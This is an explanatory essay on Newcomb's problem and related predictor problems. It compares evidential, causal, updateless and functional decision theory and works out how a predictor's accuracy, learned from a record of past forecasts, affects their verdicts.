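# Do decision theory's verdicts survive when a predictor's reliability must be learned from evidence?

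## What are predictor problems, and what do they take for granted?

A predictor problem is a decision problem in which someone forecasts your choice and sets the payoffs accordingly before you choose. Philosophers use these problems to test decision theories, which are general rules for choosing under uncertainty. In the best known, Newcomb's problem, two plausible rules conflict: pick the option that would be the best news, or pick the option with the best effects. Most discussions stipulate that the predictor is almost never wrong and never lies. A real agent would have to infer both facts from evidence, and it is not obvious that the usual verdicts would still hold.

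### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000 (K, the small sure prize). The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 (M, the large prize) or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Nothing you do now changes the contents.

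| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 (M) | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 (M + K) | $1,000 (K) |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend from Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then, in 1969, published the first article on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008). In the 1969 article he wrote that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly on what it was. Readers who wrote to Martin Gardner after his *Scientific American* column on the problem favoured one box by 5 to 2.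 In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

The case for two boxes rests on dominance, the principle that you should choose one option over another if it does better in every possible state of the world. In either column of the table, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Slate illustrates this with boxes that have glass backs and your wife sitting on the far side of the table, where she can see what is in them and wants you to take both whatever she sees.

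The case for one box rests on expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person makes. Then:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Both arguments use the same table. They differ only in whether your own choice should change the probability you give to the box being full. In the first argument that probability stays fixed, and in the second it is 1% if you take both boxes and 99% if you take only one. Nozick started as a lukewarm two-boxer and by the 1990s gave some weight to both arguments. He had noticed that convinced two-boxers switch to taking one box when the small prize drops to $1, and that most one-boxers switch to taking both when it rises to $900,000.

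### Four decision theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news. To evaluate an act A, you go through the possible states of the world S, take the probability of each state conditional on your doing A, and weight the outcomes accordingly. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, slightly simplified:

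EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A & S)

Here U is the utility of an outcome and the sum runs over the states. The $990,000 and $11,000 above come from exactly this formula, so a follower of EDT takes one box. (There is a technical exception: someone already certain of two-boxing has no conditional probability to compute for one-boxing.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The motivation is that evidence and influence can come apart. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, you have some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does nothing to the second. Robert Stalnaker proposed a remedy in a 1972 letter to David Lewis: replace the probability of the state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if you were to perform the act. Allan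 Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis's own version, from 1981, is the easiest to apply. Let each H be a full hypothesis about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. Then:

EU(A) = Σ P(H) · U(H & A)

CDT differs from EDT only in that the probability of H is not conditional on A. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do. If the first has probability p, one-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K. The difference is K for every value of p, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison and a follower of CDT takes both boxes. She may well expect the opaque box to be empty, since she can guess what the predictor concluded from her reasoning, but that expectation lowers p without changing the difference of K.

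Updateless decision theory (UDT) moves the choice to an earlier point of view. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates its first description to a post that Wei Dai published on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, before the name existed. The object of choice is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every observation you might make, and the best policy is the one that looks best by your prior beliefs, before you observe anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a later version as a calculation that the agent performs once. For every possible policy f it computes

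EU(f) = Σ w(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the world might go and w(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it follows f. It keeps the policy with the highest value, and on receiving an observation it just looks up the act. In the standard Newcomb problem there is nothing informative to observe, so the candidate policies reduce to "take one" and "take both". The predictor's forecast goes with the policy, and a follower of UDT takes one box.

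Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that more than one physical system can compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. An agent and a good enough model of that agent inside a predictor are related in the same way. FDT therefore has you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside the predictor. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so FDT recommends taking one.

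FDT and EDT give the same answer to Newcomb's problem for different reasons, but they disagree about the smoking lesion, a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking does not cause cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares give it Newcomb's payoffs, with smoking worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT, at least in the theory's simplest form, refrains because smoking would be bad news. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, and FDT's reason is that a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning. The payoffs and correlations can be the same in both problems, so a follower of FDT cannot tell from past outcomes alone which one she is in. She also has to know whether the correlation comes from something that models her reasoning or from a cause like the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has worked out how to infer this kind of dependence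 from observation and experiment, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The relationship between UDT and FDT is somewhat unclear. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) analyse FDT as two separable ideas. The first, which they call updatelessness, is evaluating a whole decision rule without first conditioning on what you have observed. The second is counting logical dependence as well as physical causation. They add that neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition, though the intended notions of dependence seem to coincide.

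### Two variants in which you learn something first

Updatelessness makes no difference until the agent observes something relevant before choosing. Two variants arrange for that.

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), you can see inside both boxes. The predictor put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind if you saw both boxes full. You see that both are full, and then you choose.

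In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, a predictor you will never meet again tosses a fair coin. You lose, and it asks you for $100. It would have paid you $10,000 if you had won, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after losing.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, both boxes full | Counterfactual mugging, after losing |
|---|---|---|---|
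| EDT | one box | both boxes | refuse |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | refuse |
| UDT | one box | one box | pay |
| FDT | one box | one box | pay |

EDT's verdict changes in the middle column because once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. For the last column, LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes EDT and CDT as dynamically inconsistent because their followers refuse when the predictor asks, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if offered the deal before the coin toss. The entries for UDT and for FDT in its updateless form follow from ranking policies using the prior.

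### What the stories stipulate

All of these verdicts hold inside stories that settle a great many facts by decree. Neal has written the decrees out for Newcomb's problem, thirteen conditions in all. Several are housekeeping (you care only about the money, you play once). Four kinds of assumption do most of the work across the literature:

- The predictor is highly accurate, and you know how accurate. Neal's participants have evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken about the setup or the accuracy.
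- The predictor is honest: it really made a forecast, and it really filled the box by the announced rule. In Yudkowsky and Soares's wording the predictor only "claims" to have done so, and their calculation then takes the claim as true. Nesov made his predictor, which forum writers call Omega, absolutely trustworthy by fiat.
- You know the method, at least well enough to rule out tricks. Neal excludes a predictor that sees the future directly, and also any change to the boxes after the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor works from some representation of you, perhaps a mental model, perhaps notes or a computer simulation.
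- You are the real chooser, standing in front of real boxes, and you know it. A predictor that simulates people in enough detail puts even this in doubt.

Authors most often leave the third assumption vague, and it alone can change people's answers. The writer in Slate would certainly take both boxes if the predictor were a human relying on statistics about how left-handers or Ph.D.s tend to choose, but would probably take one if the predictor were a genie or a genuine clairvoyant.

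Outside the story, the agent isn't given these facts. She has a record of past forecasts, possibly a short one, and the predictor's word about the rule for filling the box. She has to guess how the forecasting works, and she may have no proof that she is the original and not a copy. She must therefore estimate a probability for each thing the problem stipulates. Neal allows for a little of this uncertainty by letting the accuracy lie anywhere within a narrow band around its stated value, so that real people could know it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, goes further and gives each agent an explicit subjective model, separate from the actual frequencies in the population. EDT and CDT then become rules for maximising according to that model. An agent can follow either rule perfectly and still choose badly because her model is wrong, a possibility that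 the usual statements of the problem exclude.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

Even the accuracy stipulation is ambiguous once someone has to check it against a record. Three quantities go by the same name:

- The hit rate is the share of all past forecasts that were right, whatever people chose.
- Accuracy by action is the probability that the forecast is right given the choice made: R1 for one-boxers, R2 for two-boxers, and plain R where the two are equal.
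- Own-case accuracy is the probability you should give to the forecast about you being right, given your choice and all you know about yourself.

The first two can differ widely. Suppose people choose as Gardner's correspondents did, with five one-boxers for every two two-boxers. A predictor that examines nobody and always predicts one-boxing has a hit rate of 5/7, or about 71%, but its R1 is 100% and its R2 is zero. The opaque box is always full, so two-boxers always leave with $1,001,000, and a follower of EDT who knew this would also take both boxes. If 99 people in 100 took one box, the same predictor would have a hit rate of 99%.

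The standard statements of the problem, however, give only a hit rate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor whose similar predictions have been correct 99% of the time, and MacDermott and colleagues describe one who was right in 99% of previous cases. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 are correct only if R1 and R2 are both 0.99. Isaac Levi read the accuracy condition as a hit rate in 1975 and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that the natural reading is accuracy by action, since this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people take one box or two. His reply settles what the story should stipulate, but an agent who knows only the hit rate still lacks the values of R1 and R2 that she needs.

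Applying the predictor's accuracy for each action to your own case requires a further assumption, which Neal states as a separate condition. Given your choice, nothing else you know should change your probability that the forecast was right. The condition covers where you live, whether you hated your decision theory course, and how you have deliberated so far, including having just recalled Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes.

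## How accurate must a predictor be, and how long a record shows it?

Suppose for now that a predictor's accuracy with other people carries over to you, so that R1 and R2 are the probabilities you should use in your own case. The payoff table then determines the accuracy at which EDT and CDT start to disagree, which is much lower than stories about near-infallible predictors suggest.

### The threshold for EDT

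Let the forecast be right with probability R whichever choice you make. One-boxing is worth RM, because a one-boxer finds the box full exactly when the predictor was right about her. Two-boxing is worth K + (1 − R)M: the small prize for certain, plus the large one whenever the predictor was wrong. EDT recommends one box when

RM > K + (1 − R)M, that is, when R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With the standard prizes the threshold is 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be right one more time in two thousand forecasts, on average, than a fair coin would be. Some authors use a smaller ratio between the prizes, but Neal points out that even when the larger prize is only ten times the smaller, any accuracy above 0.55 is enough.

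If a predictor reads you correctly with probability m and otherwise tosses a coin, its accuracy is m + (1 − m)/2. Putting this into the inequality gives m > K/M. When K/M is 1/1000, a predictor that reads one person in a thousand correctly and guesses about the rest is exactly at the threshold.

When the two accuracies differ, one-boxing is worth R1·M and two-boxing K + (1 − R2)M, so the condition becomes

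R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M

or 1.001 in the standard case. Take a predictor with R1 = 0.2 and R2 = 0.9, which is wrong about four one-boxers in five. One-boxing is worth $200,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. EDT recommends one box, as it should with a sum of 1.1. What matters is how much more often one-boxers find the million than two-boxers do (here 20% against 10%), and that gap has to exceed K/M.

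CDT has no such threshold, because it gives two-boxing an expected value K higher than one-boxing whatever probability the agent assigns to a full box. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both boxes whether the predictor's accuracy is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.9999, as long as she is certain that nothing she does now can affect the contents.

UDT does the same calculation as EDT here, using the probability that the box is full under each policy. FDT does too, but it counts only the accuracy that comes from modelling the agent's decision procedure. If m is the probability that the predictor runs a faithful model of the agent, EDT, UDT and FDT all switch from two boxes to one at m = K/M. If all of the predictor's success comes from a cause like the smoking lesion, FDT recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

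### Nozick's guess about a 60% predictor

Few people would naturally change their minds at 0.5005, the accuracy above which EDT favors taking one box. In 1969 Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability only 0.6, and he called it crucial that the predictor almost certainly be correct. At 0.6, EDT values one box at $600,000 and both at $401,000, so if Nozick was right, nobody follows EDT at that accuracy.

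Neal thinks he guessed wrong and that many people would take one box. The evidence for this is indirect. Several philosophers pose the problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time and still treat it as a real conflict. Ahmed and Price defend one-boxing on the grounds that it has the better average return. They assume 95% accuracy, but their argument works equally well at 51%. A consistent defender of EDT would therefore have to take one box at 60%, but this doesn't show what other people would do.

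In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed calculating an act's expected utility under both causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT), weighting each result by one's confidence in that theory, and adding them up. Accuracy and stakes then matter by degrees. Schmidtz and Wright quote his reason, that it would be unreasonable to put absolute confidence in any one principle of decision. They add that anyone with absolute confidence in expected utility reasoning would take one box even with close to a million dollars in the transparent one. That is true only if the predictor is nearly perfect. With the 90% predictor in their example, EDT recommends taking both boxes once the transparent one holds more than $800,000.

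The proposal is easy to work out for Newcomb's problem. Give EDT weight w and CDT weight 1 − w. By EDT's reckoning one-boxing is better by (2R − 1)M − K, and by CDT's it is worse by K. The weighted sum favours one box when

w(2R − 1) > K/M

With standard prizes and a predictor that is 99% accurate, a weight on EDT of just over 0.1% is enough to favor one-boxing. At 60% accuracy, the required weight is 0.5%. So under the 1993 rule, Nozick's 1969 guess could be right only if everybody gave EDT a weight below 0.5%.

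The forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* uses the same reasoning to suggest why LessWrong readers lean towards one-boxing. With a million at stake if one-boxing is right and a thousand if two-boxing is right, even modest credence in a one-boxing theory could justify taking one box. The post's author ran a poll on this and called it a weak test.

The rule fits some of the behaviour that Nozick wanted to explain better than the rest. It easily fits one-boxers who switch when K rises to $900,000, since any weight on EDT between about 0.1% and 90% produces that pattern with a near-perfect predictor. Convinced two-boxers who switch when K drops to $1 are harder to fit, because their weight on EDT would have to lie between one in a million and one in a thousand, which is a strange amount of doubt. Perhaps people don't weigh the theories in dollars.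 The sum treats a dollar of good news and a dollar of good effects as interchangeable, and since nearly a thousand times as much is at stake under EDT, EDT's recommendation wins almost every time. A two-boxer can reasonably ask why a theory should have more influence on the choice because it counts more money.

### Why a hit rate is not enough

All of these thresholds use accuracy by action, which you can't determine from the predictor's overall accuracy alone. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 players took both boxes, and that the predictor, who examines nobody, forecast two-boxing every time. It was right 95% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so R2 is 1 and R1 is 0. The opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing pays nothing, and a follower of EDT who knows all this takes both boxes.

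The same holds for any predictor that ignores the player. If it fills the box with a fixed frequency f, then R1 = f and R2 = 1 − f, so the sum is exactly 1 for any f. EDT and CDT agree about such a predictor, so it produces no paradox. Slate overlooks this when it argues that the predictor need not be very accurate for the paradox to work. Its example is a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for every one of Gardner's correspondents.

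Levi's 1975 objection goes further. Schmidtz and Wright report him as saying that "right 90% of the time" is naturally a statement about the forecasts: of the people the predictor expected to one-box, 90% did. This does not entail that the predictor was right about 90% of those who one-boxed. The two rates can differ enough to reverse EDT's verdict. For example, a predictor might expect only ten of 100,000 players to take one box. Nine of the ten do. Of the other 99,990, 90% take both boxes as forecast, and 9,999 take one. Each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time. Yet only nine of the 10,008 one-boxers find the million, which makes one-boxing worth about $899. One of the 89,992 two-boxers finds it, which makes two-boxing worth about $1,011.

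The usual reply, and Neal's, is to specify R1 and R2 themselves, but that helps a learner only if her record lists choices along with forecasts. If it gives just a hit rate, she can sometimes still tell what EDT recommends if she also knows the share of players who made each choice. A predictor that ignores the player can't have a hit rate above the share of the more popular choice. A predictor that does better must have R1 + R2 above 1, and the excess is at least the hit rate minus the more popular choice's share, divided by the less popular choice's share. If 5% of players take one box, a hit rate of 95% doesn't show that R1 + R2 is above 1. A hit rate of 96% means the sum is at least 1 + 0.01/0.05 = 1.2, so EDT recommends one box.

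One of Neal's examples shows how much a hit rate can understate a predictor's skill. A population has two groups. In the larger, which is 80% of the total, only 5% of people one-box; in the smaller, 55% do. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each group is right about 87% of all players, barely more than the 85% it would get by always predicting two-boxing. But it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers (R1) and 89% of two-boxers (R2), so under EDT the expected payoff is about $733,000 for one-boxing and $107,000 for two-boxing. A predictor like this must be deliberately adjusted to reach the equal accuracies that most statements of the problem assume. To bring both figures to 77%, it would have to predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger.

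### Is the problem incompletely specified?

Levi thought that the story leaves out a number. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, think that it leaves out the more basic matter of how the choice and the forecast are related. They argue that the two recommendations presuppose different Bayes nets, diagrams that fix the joint probability of several variables. Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, sets out the argument with two characters. Fearful assumes that the forecast g depends on the choice y, writes the joint probability as P(g | y)P(y), and takes one box if the algorithm is accurate enough. Realist assumes that the choice is independent of the forecast, writes P(y)P(g), and takes both boxes. These assumptions are incompatible. On this analysis, no principles of choice conflict, and the problem seems paradoxical because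 the story fits either assumption. The paper also calls the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, meaning that the two assumptions conflict however accurate the algorithm is, though Fearful's choice still depends on that accuracy.

Realist's assumption amounts to R1 + R2 = 1, meaning that the predictions are unrelated to the player's choice. In that case EDT also recommends taking both boxes. A record with enough choices of each kind could refute the assumption. Neal objects that this reading discards the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill.

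A follower of CDT also doesn't have to reason like Realist. She can accept that one-boxers find the million far more often than two-boxers and still take both boxes, because Lewis's formula uses probabilities that are not conditional on the act. Even when followers of EDT and CDT agree on the joint distribution, they disagree about which probabilities to use, so specifying the distribution more fully does not end their dispute. Wolpert and Benford also hold that nothing changes if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. That seems to count against their analysis, because if someone filled the box after your choice and in response to it, your choice would influence the contents, and CDT would recommend taking one box.

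### Learning the accuracy from a record

An agent who has to learn R1 and R2 starts with a probability distribution over each. The Beta distribution is the usual choice for an unknown frequency. Beta(a, a) is symmetric around 1/2 and affects later learning as if the agent had already seen *a* correct forecasts and *a* incorrect ones. An agent with a large *a* is therefore confident that the predictor is no better than a coin toss, and needs a lot of evidence to change its mind.

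Give R1 and R2 independent Beta(a, a) priors. Both means are 1/2, they add up to 1, and EDT recommends two boxes. Now the agent watches one person take only the opaque box and find it full. Her distribution for R1 becomes Beta(a + 1, a), with mean

(a + 1)/(2a + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2)

One success with a one-boxer leaves the mean of R2 unchanged. EDT then switches to one-boxing if 1/(4a + 2) exceeds K/M, which with the standard prizes means whenever *a* is below 249.5. With a = 1, the uniform prior over accuracies, the mean of R1 rises to 2/3, and one-boxing is worth about $667,000 against $501,000 for two-boxing. One success is too little only if the agent's prior is equivalent to having seen about 500 or more forecasts, half of them wrong. Even at a = 10,000, 41 straight successes with one-boxers are enough. EDT requires more evidence when M is smaller relative to K. If M is ten times K,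 a single success changes the choice only when *a* is below 2.

An agent who has seen one success and an agent who has studied ten thousand cases will make the same choice if they arrive at the same means for R1 and R2, even though giving up $1,000 after one observation may look reckless. This is because expected utility is linear in the accuracies. Averaging R1·M over the possible values of R1 gives M times the mean of R1, however wide the distribution, and the same goes for R2. Risk aversion can change how much the agent values the million compared with the thousand, and so move the threshold, but the width of the distribution still makes no difference. Each act leads to one of two outcomes, so the distribution affects expected utility only through the average probability of a full box. The width does matter for other decisions, such as whether to wait for more evidence or to experiment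 if the game repeats.

How long a record must be thus depends on what you want it to show. The next table gives the number of forecasts, all correct, needed to make it at least 95% probable that the accuracy exceeds a given level. It assumes equal accuracies and a uniform prior.

| Accuracy to establish | Flawless forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| above 0.5005 | 4 |
| above 0.9 | 28 |
| above 0.99 | 298 |
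| above 0.9999 | 29,955 |

Mediocre predictors take longer to recognise. If 60% of the forecasts are right, the probability that R is above 0.5005 reaches 95% after about 70 forecasts. If 51% are right, it takes roughly 7,500.

Independent priors also have a weakness, because they can lead an agent to take one box even with the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing. Suppose she starts with uniform priors and sees the whole record of 1,000 players, with 950 right forecasts about two-boxers and 50 wrong ones about one-boxers. The mean of R2 rises to 951/952, and the mean of R1 falls to 1/52, or 1.9%. The sum is still 1.018. One-boxing is worth about $19,000 to her and two-boxing about $2,000, so she takes one box, although she has seen all fifty one-boxers leave with nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but her prior gave no weight to the possibility that the predictor ignores the player.

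Suppose she gives probability one half to a predictor that ignores the player and fills the box with an unknown fixed frequency, and keeps the independent priors for the other half. The probability of 1,000 empty boxes is 1/1,001 if the predictor ignores the player, and 1/51 × 1/951, or 1/48,501, under the independent priors. The record is therefore about 48 times as likely if the predictor ignores the player. One-boxing then raises the expected contents of the opaque box by only about $370, less than the $1,000 she would leave behind, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The two agents saw the same 1,000 games and differ only in their priors.

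A record of varied, last-moment choices would help more than a longer record. Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, he found a message showing that the predictor had foreseen his choice. A predictor with a fixed forecast would have been wrong in about half of those trials. If the choices split evenly, uniform priors give R1 and R2 posterior means of 0.9999 each, and any other hypotheses the prior allowed for make little difference.

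### What people do with a stated record

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave people the two figures that Levi found missing. They mainly studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to Neal, the session ended with a Newcomb question. The 40 participants were told that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. They were also told that 92% of those who had taken only Box B found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had taken both boxes.

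These figures make R1 0.92 and R2 0.83. With K/M at 0.08, their sum of 1.75 is far above the threshold of 1.08, and EDT values taking one box at 230 points and taking both at 62.5. Twenty-six participants (65%) took one box and fourteen took both. The record and the program were fictitious. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, accurate enough for a genuine conflict between EDT and CDT. But they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 answers, so Neal expects it to do worse on new people.

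The result is weak evidence of a considered view about accuracy, because the points were worth about a dollar, the whole session took some 40 minutes, and the participants had little reason to examine the claim. Shafir and Tversky suspected quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could affect the contents without believing that it can.

Newer experiments suggest that the wording of the problem can matter more than the record. In both studies in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, participants read about a machine that had made two million predictions without an error. In the first, 84.8% of 99 people refused the sure $1,000, which corresponds to one-boxing. In the second, 66.3% of 92 people took the $1,000, which corresponds to two-boxing. The second study added a sentence explaining that the machine works from information collected before the show,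 asked about the payoffs when the machine is wrong as well as when it is right, and recruited on a different website. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes most of the change to the extra questions. Both studies excluded about 70% of participants, mostly through attention and comprehension checks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, most people one-boxed in the first study and two-boxed in the second, although the stated accuracy was the same. Neither study tests Nozick's guess about 0.6, because neither varied the accuracy.

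Publishing a predictor's record can also change its accuracy. People who hear that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 may choose differently from people who hear 0.6, and Neal considers that announcing 0.7 might lead to choices that nobody could predict with more than 0.65 accuracy. He expects that some announced figure above 0.5005 would prove correct for the people who heard it, but he treats this as an empirical question. A learner should therefore check what earlier players had heard about the predictor before pooling their results.

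### Is a predictor that is never wrong a special case?

For EDT, R = 1 is much like R = 0.99. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The dispute is about CDT. Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick otherwise favoured two boxes but found the case for one compelling if you know that the predictor is never wrong. Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb would also have taken one box, because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

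One-boxers argue that if the predictor is certain to be right, nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so you are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. A two-boxer replies that even if neither of those other outcomes will happen, it doesn't follow that neither would happen if you chose otherwise. Suppose the predictor foresaw one-boxing and you do take one box. What would have happened if you had taken both depends on whether you hold the past fixed. If you do, the opaque box would still have been full, you would have had $1,001,000, and the predictor would have made its first mistake. If you let the past vary with the choice, which philosophers call backtracking, the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and left the opaque box empty.

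Jordan Howard Sobel devoted a 1988 article, "Infallible Predictors", to the question. CDT's recommendation depends on what "infallible" means. If it means only that the predictor is in fact always right, then on the reading that holds the past fixed, one of two conditionals is false: "if I one-boxed, it would have predicted that" or "if I two-boxed, it would have predicted that". *Two-boxing is irrational* spells out this consequence and doubts that the reading is a plausible account of English, since speakers often let the past vary in such sentences. But a follower of CDT only needs to know what her act can influence, and the story stipulates that it cannot influence the box. If "infallible" instead means that the predictor would have been right whatever you did, because the contents depend on your act, CDT recommends one box, but the stipulation of no influence no longer holds.

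Schmidtz and Wright describe a case in which two-boxing is plainly right although the predictor has never erred. The predictor has no million and never fills the box. Each player is told this and so takes both boxes, and every forecast of two-boxing comes true. They think this is the only scenario with real causal independence in which a predictor that is never wrong makes sense. EDT also recommends two-boxing here, since the player knows that the box is empty. The perfect record includes no one-boxers, and R1 would have been zero if anyone had tested it.

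Neal leaves the perfect predictor out of his analysis because he doesn't see how one could exist in the real world, or how a participant could be certain that she was facing one. The Beta calculation supports the second doubt. After n correct forecasts and no errors, a uniform prior gives a mean accuracy of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 0.9999995 after two million forecasts and never reaches 1. Even an agent who initially gives probability one half to exact infallibility, and spreads the rest evenly over lower accuracies, still has some doubt after any finite record. If Nozick was right that the rational choice changes at R = 1, an agent who learns about her predictor only from its record will never be certain enough to change her choice.

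## Does a record about other people apply to you?

A record of past players gives frequencies for people in general, but EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act and on everything else the agent knows. The R1 and R2 that an outside observer reads off the record are therefore right for you only if nothing you know about yourself changes them. Let *a* be the probability that the opaque box is full given that you take only that box, and *b* the probability that it is full given that you take both, each also conditional on everything else you know. The predictor's accuracy in your case is *a* if you take one box and 1 − *b* if you take both. As before, EDT recommends one box when *a* − *b* is above K/M, or 0.001 with the standard prizes. Whether the record applies to you matters mostly if you follow EDT, since CDT's advice doesn't depend on accuracy.

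Neal uses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing, to show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. An oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant, a graduate student in philosophy, mentions that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, and Viger, Hefer and Viger present this as a joke at her expense. But her classmates had just scoffed at a one-boxer, so she could tell that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra would have left the opaque box empty. She should therefore not use the 99% figure, although it is correct. For her, *a* and *b* are both close to zero, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

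In Neal's next version of the story, the contestant has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has no idea what philosophy students think about Newcomb's problem. If she regards herself as a typical student, her own choice is evidence of what the others choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, she may suspect that Cassandra has no skill at predicting people like her, since a few wrong predictions about such people would barely lower a 99% success rate.

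### A predictor that works from groups

To say exactly what such a contestant should believe, Neal describes a predictor that anyone with enough money and few scruples could build today. It sorts players into groups by traits it can observe, such as birthplace, height or having taken a philosophy course. Group i makes up a share wᵢ of the population, and a proportion qᵢ of its members take one box. The predictor finds out which group a player belongs to and forecasts one-boxing with probability pᵢ. Its accuracies are

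R1 = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R2 = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

R1 is the share of all players who take one box after a correct forecast, divided by the share of all players who take one box. R2 is the same ratio for two-boxers.

To estimate the qᵢ, the predictor has to deceive people, because they may choose differently in a real game than they say they would in a hypothetical one. The predictor stages games with faked evidence that its accuracy is R, counts the choices in each group, and works out whether R is attainable. If it isn't, the predictor starts again with new people and a lower R.

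For Neal's two-group population, met earlier in connection with hit rates, the numbers are:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Proportion who take one box | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Its one-boxers, as a share of all players | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Its two-boxers, as a share of all players | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Probability of a one-boxing forecast | 0.139 | 1 |

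The last row gives the forecasts that equalise R1 and R2. With one-boxing forecast for everyone in the smaller group, the probability p₁ for the larger group has to satisfy

(0.04p₁ + 0.11) / 0.15 = 0.76(1 − p₁) / 0.85

The solution is p₁ = 0.139, and both sides are then 0.770, the highest equal accuracy this predictor can reach.

Making a predictor equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers can lead to odd forecasts. Suppose one person in ten belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside that group does. The highest accuracy the predictor can reach for both one-boxers and two-boxers is 94%. To reach it, the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94% of the group, although most of its members take both boxes. Its overall accuracy is then also 94%, lower than the 96% it would get by forecasting two-boxing for everybody.

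### What a player should conclude

In the two-group example, EDT recommends taking both boxes to a player who knows her group and the forecast rule, even though the predictor predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers correctly. In the larger group, the opaque box is full with probability 0.139 whatever she does, so one-boxing is worth about $139,000 and two-boxing about $140,000. In the smaller group, the box is certainly full. The gap between *a* and *b* is therefore zero in both groups.

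Now let her know the rule but not her group, perhaps because the predictor sorts people by brain volume or by a gene variant. She starts with a probability of 0.2 that she is in the smaller group. If she takes one box, that rises to 0.11/0.15, or 73%, because most one-boxers belong to the smaller group. The probability that the box is full is then

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

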